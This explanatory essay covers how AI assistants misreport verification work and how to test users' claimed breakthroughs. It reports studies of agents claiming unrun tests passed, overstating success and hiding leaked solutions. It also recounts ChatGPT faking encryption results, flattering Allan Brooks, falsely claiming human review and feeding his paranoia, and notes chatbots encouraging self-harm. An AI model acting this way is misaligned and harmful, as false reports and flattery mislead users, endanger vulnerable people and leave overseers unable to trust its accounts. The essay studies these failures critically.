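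Schwartz had some success asking again until no new errors appeared, and having GPT and Claude check each other's work. In a few cases, Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed the same terms. Schwartz also gave Claude a standing instruction to show each calculation or say it didn't know, but found that written instructions only slightly reduced false claims of verification.

Newer models seem to misreport their work less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how often, during training, a model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, the rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. In simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 also made fewer false claims that a task was complete or verified than earlier models did. The 0.18% probably underestimates the rate of all false reports, because the classifier used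 to detect them flagged only clear-cut cases. The ten fabricated runs that Ran and colleagues confirmed in answers to environmental science problems are a lower bound for a similar reason.

An assistant can avoid reporting results from code it never ran by taking every number in its report from the saved output of a run and naming the script that produced it. To confirm that the code ran, the user can check the record of tool use that many apps display separately from the reply. A block of code and output inside the reply is not proof, because a model can invent output in the same format. If the script uses a recorded random seed, the user can also rerun it and compare the numbers.

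When an assistant can't run a check, it needs an acceptable way to report that. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight AI models programming tasks with deliberate obstacles, such as files that the agent could not change. Among runs that needed outside help, 34.0% used up their whole budget of steps, compared with 6.7% when the agents also had a tool for passing the problem to a person. The agents' messages to that person nearly always named the obstacle, but a language model that reviewed the messages judged that 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and what it had verified.

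The agents could also submit work marked `verified=false`. A test harness for users' claims could include "not run" as a result alongside "passed" and "failed", so that the assistant doesn't have to report a test it didn't run as passed or failed.

### Real checks with inflated conclusions

A report can also mislead when every test in it took place. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared agents' reports with records of what the agents had done. They started with conversations in which a developer had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 such claims, some of which belonged to more than one category:

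| Problem | Share of 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | A plugin passed a test with a stand-in for the real program, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally. It hung. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one component for silent audio without ruling out the others. |
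| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a new fix was running and healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version. |

These percentages cover only problems that users noticed and agents admitted, so they don't measure how often reports are wrong. To estimate that rate, Yang and colleagues drew 500 other sessions at random and looked at one report from each where they could. Of the 435 reports that suited the study, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support, and 100 of those contained more than one.

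The 69.3% figure is therefore not the share of reports that overstate success. The accuracy figures that the researchers published for an automatic detector imply that roughly one claim in five was unfaithful. The 37% figure doesn't apply to individual claims, since a typical report made about six claims that the researchers could judge.

The 37.24% is also much higher than Anthropic's 0.18%, mainly because the two studies counted different things. Anthropic's classifier looked for reports that plainly contradicted the model's actions. Yang and colleagues also counted claims that went beyond the evidence, such as the assurance about the plugin.

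Neither rate measures how often an assistant will misreport a test of a user's claim. The developers in Yang's study worked on public projects and had agreed to share their logs, and the agents mostly edited software. A test of one formula gives an assistant less to misreport than a long programming session. But a developer can often see that a program still doesn't start, while a user with a new theory of prime numbers may have no such way to notice a false report.

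An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks whose files already contained the solution. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user. The code may have been correct, but the user couldn't tell that the model had copied it. Similarly, an assistant that recomputes a user's number should say whether it saw that number beforehand, because agreement is weaker evidence if it did.

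A passing test can also make an agent misjudge its own work. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes an agent's attempt to fix a `flush()` command in the web framework Django. The command is meant to send out waiting text immediately. The agent made every write flush automatically, but the command itself still did nothing. The test passed because it checked only whether any flush had happened. The agent could accurately report that the test passed, but not that the command was fixed. The change also caused errors with output devices that could write but not flush.

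In a separate experiment, Gao gave records of test runs to two models and asked them to report the facts and a verdict. All 122 verdicts they gave were correct, but 16 of the responses misreported facts and 11 others claimed more than the records supported.

A second model can catch many of these problems if it compares the draft report with the full record. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.71% of them. When they also told it what kinds of problem to look for, it caught 86.98%, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They note that the detector and their own labels may share errors, so the true figures could be lower. Still, an assistant can easily check which line of output supports each sentence in its report, and whether that line came from the version and inputs the sentence describes.

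### Writing a scope statement

A scope statement tells the reader what the assistant tested, on what, and what remains untested. Suppose a user claims that a program correctly sorts every list of whole numbers. The assistant tests it, finds no errors and is about to write "verified". The table shows what it could write instead:

| Part | For the sorting program |
|---|---|
| The exact claim tested | The program puts any list of whole numbers in increasing order without losing or adding any. |
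| What ran, and on which inputs | 10,000 random lists of up to 1,000 numbers between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000, compared with the output of Python's own sort. |
| The result | All 10,000 matched. |
| What would have counted as failure | One list that didn't match, or one crash. |
| What remains untested | Longer lists and larger numbers. |
| What the result does not imply | That the program sorts every list, or that it is faster than existing methods. |

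In a conversation this can be two or three sentences:

> Your program correctly sorted all 10,000 random lists I tried, each with up to 1,000 numbers between minus one million and one million. I would have counted a single mismatch or crash as a failure. I didn't test longer lists or larger numbers, so this doesn't prove that it sorts every list. I also didn't compare its speed with other methods.

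The fourth part is easy to leave out, but it lets the reader judge how demanding the test was. If the assistant can't name a result that would have counted as failure, the test probably couldn't have failed. The last two parts differ because more tests can fill a gap in what the assistant tested, but no number of random lists would show that the program sorts every list. For an argument checked in Lean, these parts should cover any assumptions and whether the formal statement matches the user's claim.

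"Your attack works" is a worse report than "verified", because it can be based on true results and still give the opposite of the right answer. Suppose a user claims to break RSA with a factoring program whose running time grows with the cube of the number of bits. The program succeeds on the first two sizes the assistant tries. A good report would be:

> Your program factors small numbers, but it doesn't threaten RSA. I ran it on 20 new random numbers at each of three sizes, with a limit of ten minutes per number. It factored all the 40-bit numbers in about 0.03 seconds each and all the 60-bit numbers in about 30 seconds each, but none of the 80-bit ones. If your claim were right, going from 40 to 60 bits would multiply the time by about 3.4, and I had set 10 as the most I would accept. The time actually grew by a factor of about 1,000, as it does with trial division. I didn't test badly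 made keys, so the program may still break some of those.

The trouble with "the maths checks out" is that "the maths" could mean the arithmetic, the derivation or the whole theory. Suppose a user has a theory in which the inverse of the fine-structure constant is exactly 4π³ + π² + π, and the assistant has confirmed the sum. It should write something like this:

> Your arithmetic is right, but the formula doesn't match the measured constant. It gives 137.036304, and the measured value is 137.035999, with an uncertainty of about 0.00000002. I would have counted a gap of more than five times the uncertainty as a failure, and this gap is more than 14,000 times the uncertainty. I haven't checked your derivation line by line, so I can't tell you where it goes wrong. But if it leads to exactly this number, it contains either a mistake or a false assumption.

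Both of these reports start with the verdict on the user's claim, so a reader who stops after the first sentence will still have the right answer.

Some calculations don't need all six parts. If a user asks for 17% of 240, the assistant can just give the answer. A full statement is worth the space when the claim is surprising, when someone may rely on it, or when the test covers much less than the claim.

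### When the report leaves the conversation

A user may post a screenshot of the assistant's verdict or email it to a mathematician, so that readers see only a sentence or two of the conversation. If the assistant wrote "Your program passed every test" and put the limits of the testing in the next paragraph, the user may crop them out without meaning to mislead anyone. Someone who then repeats the result as "the AI verified it" also leaves out the number of tests and the range of inputs.

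The assistant can make its report harder to crop into an endorsement by putting the result and its main limit in the same sentence, for example "It factored 20 random 40-bit numbers, which every standard method can do." A heading such as "Verification complete" or a green tick adds no information to that sentence, and someone could easily show it without the limit.

If the user plans to submit the work somewhere, the assistant can write a short note to go with it:

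> On 5 December 2026 an AI assistant ran the attached script on 10,000 random lists and found no errors. Nobody has proved that the method is correct, and no specialist has reviewed it.

The note should also name the model and the version of the program that the assistant tested. If the script is attached, the recipient can repeat the test without trusting the assistant or the user. An attached script wouldn't have helped much with the invented flaws that people reported to curl unless someone had run it before submitting the report, because the maintainers' time was scarce.

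Labels can mislead even when nobody crops anything. For example, "comes with Lean code" could mislead readers about some of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Labels can also sway AI systems, much as a verdict attributed to an expert swayed the AI judges that Brown and colleagues tested. If a user saves "verified by AI" in a project's notes and starts a new chat, the next assistant may rely on that verdict without repeating the test.

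Yang and colleagues warn about the same problem in software projects, where whoever continues the work reads the report instead of retracing the steps behind it. In the case of the miscounted list, the agent had to correct the total in a saved status file as well as in the conversation. An assistant that finds a mistake in an earlier report should therefore say which sentence it is withdrawing, give the corrected result and ask where the user has sent or saved the old one.

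Yang and colleagues recommend that agents state the version they tested, the test conditions, the supporting record and what remains unverified. They haven't tested whether such statements change what recipients decide. A careful scope statement gives readers the information they need, but they may not read it or pass it on.

### Hedging until the answer disappears

An assistant that has learned to avoid overclaiming may overcorrect and understate its results. Suppose it finds that the user's revised claim about n² + n + 41 fails at n = 44. It could write that the formula "shows promising behaviour but may not hold in every case, and further investigation would be valuable". No part of that is false, but the user could reasonably conclude that the claim might still be true. The assistant should write that the claim is false and give the counterexample.

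In Gao's experiments, a Qwen3 model reported the facts of a test run correctly in 40 of 50 responses but gave the right verdict in only 32. In the other eight of those 40, it had the facts it needed but wrongly declined to reach a verdict. This result comes from one model under one set of conditions, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

Penalising false statements without rewarding useful ones could make omissions more common. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can avoid every false claim by leaving things out. One agent reported that it had added an explanatory label in seven places on a website, but it had missed one of them. A corrected report should list the six places where the agent added the label and name the one it missed. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, but it would hide work the agent had done. To check whether a scoring method encourages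 such omissions, Yang and colleagues suggest scoring three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one with too many hedges, and confirming that the accurate one scores best.

Withholding doubtful answers isn't necessarily a good substitute for checking them. Gurram tested a simple monitor that held back an agent's answer if the record looked suspicious. The monitor reduced wrong answers mainly by holding back so many answers overall, and it did no better than holding back the same share at random.

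Asking for too much evidence can also make reports less useful. The detector built by Yang and colleagues flagged an agent's report that installing some software had created a certain file. The file had been absent before, the installation had succeeded, and installing that software normally creates the file, but nobody had looked for it afterwards. An assistant that applied this standard to its own reports would attach a warning to almost every sentence, and the user could not tell which warnings mattered.

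A caveat is worth reporting if it could change the verdict. If the assistant tested a sorting program only on short lists, it should say so, because the program might fail on long ones. But if the assistant has found a list that the program sorts wrongly, and has checked that result by hand, the claim that the program sorts every list is false regardless of how it handles the untested lists. The assistant can still say that the program might be easy to fix, as long as it keeps that separate from the verdict on the version it tested.

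Sometimes a test doesn't settle the question, and the assistant should say so as plainly as it would report a pass or a failure. For example, if a user claims only that a method eventually gives the right answer, and the method runs out of time on every input, the assistant should report "undecided". It can then suggest a further test, such as running the method on smaller inputs or allowing it an hour instead of ten minutes.

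## Executable checks and delusions of discovery

Even a clear report may have little effect on a user who is already certain. Since 2025, some people have come out of long chatbot conversations with a delusion of discovery, which is a firm but false belief, reinforced by a chatbot, that they have made a major scientific or technical breakthrough. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who have had delusional conversations with chatbots, had 300 members in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘I applied to be pope’* (2026). Not all of them thought they had discovered something.

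In one of the best-documented cases, the user kept asking for proof. The tests he got in reply strengthened his belief.

### The Allan Brooks case

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from near Toronto who had not finished high school, asked ChatGPT about pi on 6 May 2025. The conversation soon led to a theory called "chronoarithmics", in which numbers gain new properties over time. The New York Times analysed his chat history for an article that DT Next also published, as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

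*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a profile in the magazine Toronto Life, describes an early test. ChatGPT suggested applying the theory to the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items to pack so that their total value is as high as possible within a weight limit. It guided Brooks through setting up Google Colab, a service for running Python programs. Brooks had no idea what his code was doing, and his old laptop spent hours processing it. Standard methods already solve many knapsack problems exactly, so the run needed one of them as a baseline. The theory also let the items' values and weights change over time, which makes the problem different from the standard one.

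ChatGPT then turned to encryption. According to the New York Times, it first wrote real programs to break encryption, but when these made little progress, it faked success. Terence Tao told the newspaper that language models often cheat when asked for code to verify something. Brooks didn't have the expertise to tell a real result from an invented one. He believed that the world's encryption was unsafe and sent warnings to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other institutions.

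Both articles report that only one expert replied, but they differ on what happened next. In the New York Times, a mathematician at a US federal agency asked for proof of the exploits. In Milton's account, a cryptography expert sent Brooks puzzles to crack with the theory and then stopped responding. These may be the same person. Neither article reports whether Brooks sent answers. The puzzles could have been the best test in the episode, because the expert would have recognized any wrong answer that ChatGPT invented.

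### A neutral question in a new chat

Brooks also consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini. Milton reports that the first time, Gemini replied that Brooks would have a mind "almost unprecedented in human history" if the theory were viable. This conditional statement could be true even if the theory was nonsense, but it read like praise, and ChatGPT agreed with it. The New York Times article leaves out this first attempt.

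By 24 May, dozens of researchers had ignored Brooks's messages about an alien signal that ChatGPT claimed to have decoded with the theory. That day he opened a new chat with Gemini. He had realised that his earlier prompts were leading, so he described the discovery as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "approaching 0%". For the next half hour Brooks copied each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT admitted that the discoveries were false. The episode had lasted 19 days by Milton's count and 21 by the newspaper's.

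A neutral question in a new chat ended a belief that faked tests had strengthened. Neither account describes Gemini running any code. It judged the claim from a description, and if it relied mainly on how rarely such claims are true, it could also have dismissed a real discovery. We can't tell from one case how much the neutral wording mattered compared with the new chat or the experts' silence.

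An experiment by the newspaper suggests that starting a new chat mattered. Its reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the conversation, each with fewer than 20 messages, and asked for the next reply. Wherever the two models joined the conversation, they responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both affirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. The test was small and the models are now long out of date, so current ones may respond differently, but the results suggest that asking a second model to continue a long chat is a poor way to get a second opinion.

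ChatGPT kept claiming to have done things it hadn't, even after Brooks stopped believing in the theory. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, describes an analysis by Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI. ChatGPT told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation for human review, which it could not do. Adler had spent four years at the company, yet he found the messages so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had added the feature. Brooks, who had no such background, had even less chance of spotting a faked decryption by reading ChatGPT's account of it.

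### Failed tests in the chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Nine of the 19 logs included new pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. A Gemini model labelled every message using 28 categories, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on a sample of 560 items.

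The model labelled 37.5% of chatbot messages as attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. That figure is probably too high, because most of the human raters agreed with only four of the 13 such labels in the sample. The model also labelled 36.7% of messages as misrepresenting the chatbot's own abilities, but the raters confirmed only five of 14 such labels. Both behaviours were real and common, but the percentages are rough.

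In one log from the study, a user's method failed to find a factor on its first run. The chatbot replied that this did not make the idea wrong, because they were still in "Phase 1 of physical verification". In another log, a user who believed in telepathic communication with the chatbot ran experiments with it to test this. Both users were willing to test their ideas, but the chatbot they relied on to help with the tests or explain the results had also encouraged those ideas.

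Moore and colleagues also found that conversations tended to continue longer after a message that attributed grand significance to the user. Excited users may both attract praise and write more, so this doesn't show that the praise kept people talking. The participants were volunteers, many of them from a support group, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't be used to estimate how often chatbots cause delusions.

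### When every reported result is true

A chatbot can sustain a false belief without inventing anything. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user who starts undecided between two possibilities, one of which is true. In each round, the user states an opinion, more often picking the possibility they think is more likely. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. The user then updates their belief with Bayes' rule.

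An impartial chatbot reports one of the two pieces at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, inventing it if necessary. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. When every reply was sycophantic, the user became at least 99% sure of the false possibility in half of the conversations.

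The researchers then limited the chatbot to true evidence. False certainty became less common, but it was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced false certainty but didn't eliminate it. Among warned users, a chatbot that selected true evidence misled more people than one that made evidence up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective evidence leaves fewer signs of sycophancy for users to detect.

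An assistant that selectively reports successful checks can have the same effect. Suppose a check passes 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5 and a failure divides them by 1.5. In each round, the assistant runs two independent checks of a false claim and reports one result, choosing a pass if there is one. At least one check will pass in 1 − 0.6² = 64% of rounds. A user who starts at 50% confidence in the claim and thinks the assistant is running one check per round will reach 99% after about 43 rounds on average, although every reported result was accurate. If the assistant reported both checks each time, 60% of the results would be failures and the user would move towards the truth.

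The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* points out that the model reduces complex beliefs to a yes-or-no question, and that nobody knows how often such spirals happen to real people. The simulated user's only source of evidence is the chatbot, whereas Brooks also had his family, a second chatbot and the silence of the experts. A test whose answer comes from outside the conversation would be another source of evidence.

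### Other claimed discoveries

Joe Alary's belief that he was close to a grand unified theory of physics ended after outside programmers looked at his files. He had been using a chatbot to build an AI companion, and Milton reports that he spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment. He then hired the programmers to make an interface for the companion. In his files they found meaningless blocks of pseudo-code, each saved over the one before. They hadn't set out to test his claims, but they needed a working program to do their job.

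A sandbox would have been less useful to Tom Millar, a former prison officer from Sudbury, Ontario. With ChatGPT's help, he submitted dozens of papers to scientific journals and wrote a book of nearly 400 pages on a unified theory of the universe. A program can test little of such a theory unless the theory predicts specific numbers. The Straits Times reports that Millar began to have doubts about a month after his wife left him, when he read a news article about another Canadian with a similar experience.

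In August 2025, while Millar still believed in his theory, OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less, but he managed to switch back to the older model. A user who dislikes a test result can also switch models or take the claim to another company's chatbot.

### How to offer a test to a convinced user

Neither the two studies nor the reports on Brooks, Alary and Millar describe a trial in which researchers offered convinced users a test and measured the effect on their beliefs. Chandra and colleagues tried their remedies only on simulated users. The advice below is therefore based on reasoning from a few cases and may be wrong.

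The user should be able to recognise success without understanding any code. Brooks could watch his knapsack program run, but that didn't help him, because he didn't know what a meaningful result would look like. The answer should also be something the assistant doesn't know and can't make up. ChatGPT had told Brooks that their work made all codes and passwords obsolete, so an assistant could have written:

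> I don't think this method breaks encryption, and I was wrong to tell you it had. Here is a test I can't fake. You could write a sentence with a few random words in it, save it in a file, encrypt the file with a password of 20 random letters and digits, and send me only the encrypted file. If the method works, I should be able to tell you the sentence. If I can't within an hour, would you agree that the method doesn't break this kind of encryption?

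A password like that has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values, so guessing won't work, and whoever wrote the real sentence would easily spot an invented one. If the user might give away the sentence by accident, a friend can choose it and keep the password. A friend can also choose the numbers used to test a factoring method.

A second file with a three-digit password can serve as a positive control. The assistant can open it by trying all 1,000 possibilities, which shows the user what a real success looks like. The assistant should explain beforehand that any computer can do this, so that the user doesn't mistake the control for evidence that their own method works.

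In the message above, the assistant gives its opinion first because a user could take the offer of a test as a sign that the claim is promising. It also withdraws the earlier false report, because otherwise the user would have one apparent success to weigh against the failure.

Getting the user to agree on what a failure would mean is probably the hardest part. Committing beforehand may help, as eggsyntax argued, but we don't know whether it works for people in Brooks's position. If the user won't accept any result as a failure, the assistant shouldn't run the test and should explain that it can't settle the question.

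A new session should run the test with only the agreed wording and the file, because a long conversation can lead even a different model to go along with the story. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed part of the transcript for the New York Times, warned that a new chat may not really be new if the chatbot remembers earlier ones, so the user should turn off memory first.

A test will probably help some people more than others. Moore and colleagues quote the standard psychiatric definition of delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. If a user's belief fits that definition, a failed test may do little to change it. Brooks gave up his belief within about half an hour of hearing a good case against it. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's therapist did not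 think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Since professionals disagreed about him, an assistant should not try to diagnose a user from how they react to a failed test.

### How a test can make things worse

The user may treat passing a trivial test as proof. Milton writes that the cryptographic puzzles in Brooks's case started off simply, before ChatGPT claimed to have cracked modern cryptography. If an assistant factors a 40-bit number for someone in Brooks's state, the result is correct, but it gives them a new reason to email the government. A weak test is a reasonable place to start with most users, but when a user is already convinced, the assistant should skip any test that a worthless method could pass, except a clearly labelled control.

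After a failure, the user or the assistant can always suggest a repair, such as adding a parameter to the method or limiting the theory to a different kind of key. Testing a revised claim as a new one is normally good practice, but here it can keep the conversation going for weeks. The assistant can agree with the user in advance on a limit, such as one rerun if a control shows that the harness was faulty. Once that limit is reached, the assistant can suggest that the user take a break of several days or show the method to someone who knows the subject. It should not offer to improve the method, because it would then be helping to build the theory again.

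Long tests also give the belief time to grow. While Brooks waited for his laptop to finish, ChatGPT predicted that his theory might explain consciousness or time travel. A one-minute test is better for such a user than a slightly more informative one that runs all night. If a long run is unavoidable, the assistant should suggest that the user close the chat until the run finishes.

A user or assistant can also treat a failed test as further evidence of a discovery. When experts didn't reply to Brooks, ChatGPT told him that his findings were too serious for them to answer, and later that at least one security agency was probably watching him. An assistant can reduce this risk by giving the ordinary explanation, that the method doesn't work, as soon as the test fails.

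### When to stop testing

Sometimes getting the user help is more urgent than testing the claim. Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference Developed During Intense*, reports the case of a student in his twenties with no history of mental illness who developed severe mania over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from American tariffs. He was admitted to a psychiatric ward, and seven months after leaving it he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

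An assistant could have tested his method against the next month's share prices. But a month of testing might have delayed his treatment, and a few lucky predictions could have made him more certain that the method worked.

The assistant should put off testing if the user has hardly slept or eaten for days, thinks that someone is watching them, has stopped taking prescribed medicine or is about to spend their savings on the discovery. In the cases above, Brooks skipped meals and looked through his curtains for a black van, and Alary refused to take mood stabilisers after his chatbot supported his doubts about them. The assistant should stop testing at once if the user mentions suicide or violence.

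The assistant can then say that the test can wait, because a method that works today will still work next week. It can ask whether the user is sleeping and eating, encourage them to call a relative or doctor, and direct them to emergency services if anyone is in danger. It should not agree with the theory to keep the user calm. Nina Vasan, the psychiatrist who read Brooks's chat, wants chatbots to interrupt very long conversations, suggest sleep and remind users that a chatbot is not a superhuman intelligence.

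Chatbots have responded badly when users express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Moore and colleagues examined 69 such messages from participants and found that the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Several participants went through repeated crises, so the researchers doubt that giving out a crisis line number is enough for everyone. They suggest exploring whether trained responders could join the chat directly.

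Relatives may not know what to say either. 404 Media notes that there is no handbook for talking to a friend in this state. When Brooks's older brother told him to snap out of it, ChatGPT sympathised and offered to write a version of the story that the brother would accept. Étienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, recommends LEAP (listen, empathise, agree, partner), a method developed for psychosis. Agreeing here means finding common ground, such as the person's exhaustion, without endorsing the belief.

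Losing the belief can be dangerous too. Brooks said that realising the truth was devastating. Dennis Biesma, a Dutch IT worker, saw his chatbot as a digital girlfriend and spent heavily on an app to share it with the world. According to The Straits Times, he attempted suicide after he came home from hospital and faced what he had done. An assistant should therefore avoid running a decisive test late at night for someone who is alone. It can suggest waiting until morning and having a friend there.

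If the claim fails the test, the assistant should say so plainly and acknowledge that a chatbot helped create the false belief. It can then help with practical problems. For example, someone who has warned a security agency about broken encryption may want help writing a two-sentence retraction.
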